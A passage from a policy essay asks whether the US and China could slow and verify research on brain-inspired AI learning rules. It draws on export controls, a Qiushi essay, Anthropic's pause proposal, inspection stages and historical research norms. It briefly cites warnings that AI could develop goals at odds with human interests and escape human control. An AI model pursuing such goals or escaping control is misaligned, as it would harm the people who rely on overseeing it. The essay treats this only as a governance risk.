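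These rules would do little to contain a learning algorithm, because they restrict what leaves China but not research inside the country. The commerce ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Export controls often exempt published science, but this exemption means the controls would no longer cover the cortex's learning rule if a Chinese laboratory found and published it.

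In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the policy analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Leaders of Chinese AI companies talk openly about AI that improves itself, and one company, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

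The United States and China also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September. After meeting President Xi Jinping on November 19, President Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails", though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers.

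This is reasonable evidence that Chinese officials would discuss loss of control, but it is almost no evidence about whether they would slow brain-inspired AI, which China's own plan has promoted for a decade. Given the *Qiushi* essay, r might be slightly lower than an American skeptic would assume, but a funder would be unwise to count on r being negative.

### Whether anyone could check

When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, it said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also concludes that such an arrangement would need both American and Chinese participation. Anthropic's own delay is hard to verify from outside. A commenter under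 StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

Anthropic offered the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors could verify the 1987 treaty because missiles are large and countable, and because they could watch the factory gates. Data centers that train frontier models share some of these features, but research on a learning rule has them only at its beginning and end.

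| Stage | What an inspector could observe | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Recording from animals and mapping brains | Laboratories, microscopes, grants, staff | Good, but most of this work is medical |
| Testing learning rules on small models | A few chips among millions | Very poor |
| Training a general AI on a few hundred chips | Cloud accounts or a chip registry | Poor to fair |
| Running millions of copies | Large data centers | Good, but too late |

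The second stage matters most. Two ordinary servers with sixteen H100s in total could run about 920 tests a day of the size described earlier, and neither their electricity use nor their purchase would distinguish them from a hospital's image-analysis system.

Inspectors could monitor people instead of chips. Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, independent specialists who get roughly the same access to an AI company as its employees. He borrows the idea from banks, where supervisors sometimes work on site, and calls it the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Evaluators inside Flourish could see what its researchers were testing. But they would also learn the algorithm if the company found it, and they can be placed only in companies that somebody already suspects. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable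 pacing across the frontier". Evaluators could realistically be placed in the few companies at the frontier, but not in several thousand university laboratories.

A sudden stop in publication can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. If American neuroscientists stopped publishing on how the cortex learns because they had honestly agreed to restrain themselves, a Chinese analyst would see the same pattern and could mistake their restraint for a secret project.

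### Norms without inspectors

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without verification. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but biologists appear to have observed the pause until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules seven months later. Szilard also succeeded on his second attempt, in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on a flawed measurement of their own and chose heavy water, which was much scarcer.

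An open norm could work in brain research for several reasons. It only needs to reduce effort, so a few violations don't make it worthless while the search is still going on. Academics gain little from a result they can't publish or mention, so secret work is unattractive to most of them. Colleagues in a small field also tend to know what the others are doing. Most importantly, a norm spreads across borders through coauthors and former students, so the people best able to replace the missing work would often be the ones observing the norm, whereas a national funding rule doesn't affect r in this way.

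At least one scientist in China could argue for such a norm from inside the field. Yi Zeng built his career on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The opposing evidence is also strong. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then greatly expanded its secret program. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, although a large international meeting had called such work irresponsible three years earlier. The norm partly recovered, since a Chinese court sent him to prison and no one else has openly done the same. But his breach affected a few children, whereas a learning algorithm would stay available to everyone once published. A norm can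 lengthen the search for such an algorithm, but after someone finds it, the unilateralist's curse applies, because any one group that has it can release it despite the others' restraint.

Biologists in 1974 also accepted that there might be a danger, expected the pause to be short, and had no investors waiting for the results. By the earlier spending estimate, companies account for about 37% of the work on brain-inspired learning, and they have little reason to observe an academic norm. If 60% of the remaining researchers observed it, and others replaced a quarter of the work they gave up, world effort would fall by 28%, and a search that would otherwise take ten years would take about 14. That is longer than under the broad American funding rule with half the work replaced, and the norm would not affect research on disease. If only 6% of those researchers observed the norm, the search would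 take 10.3 years. The field's own roadmap suggests that 6% is much closer to present opinion than 60%.
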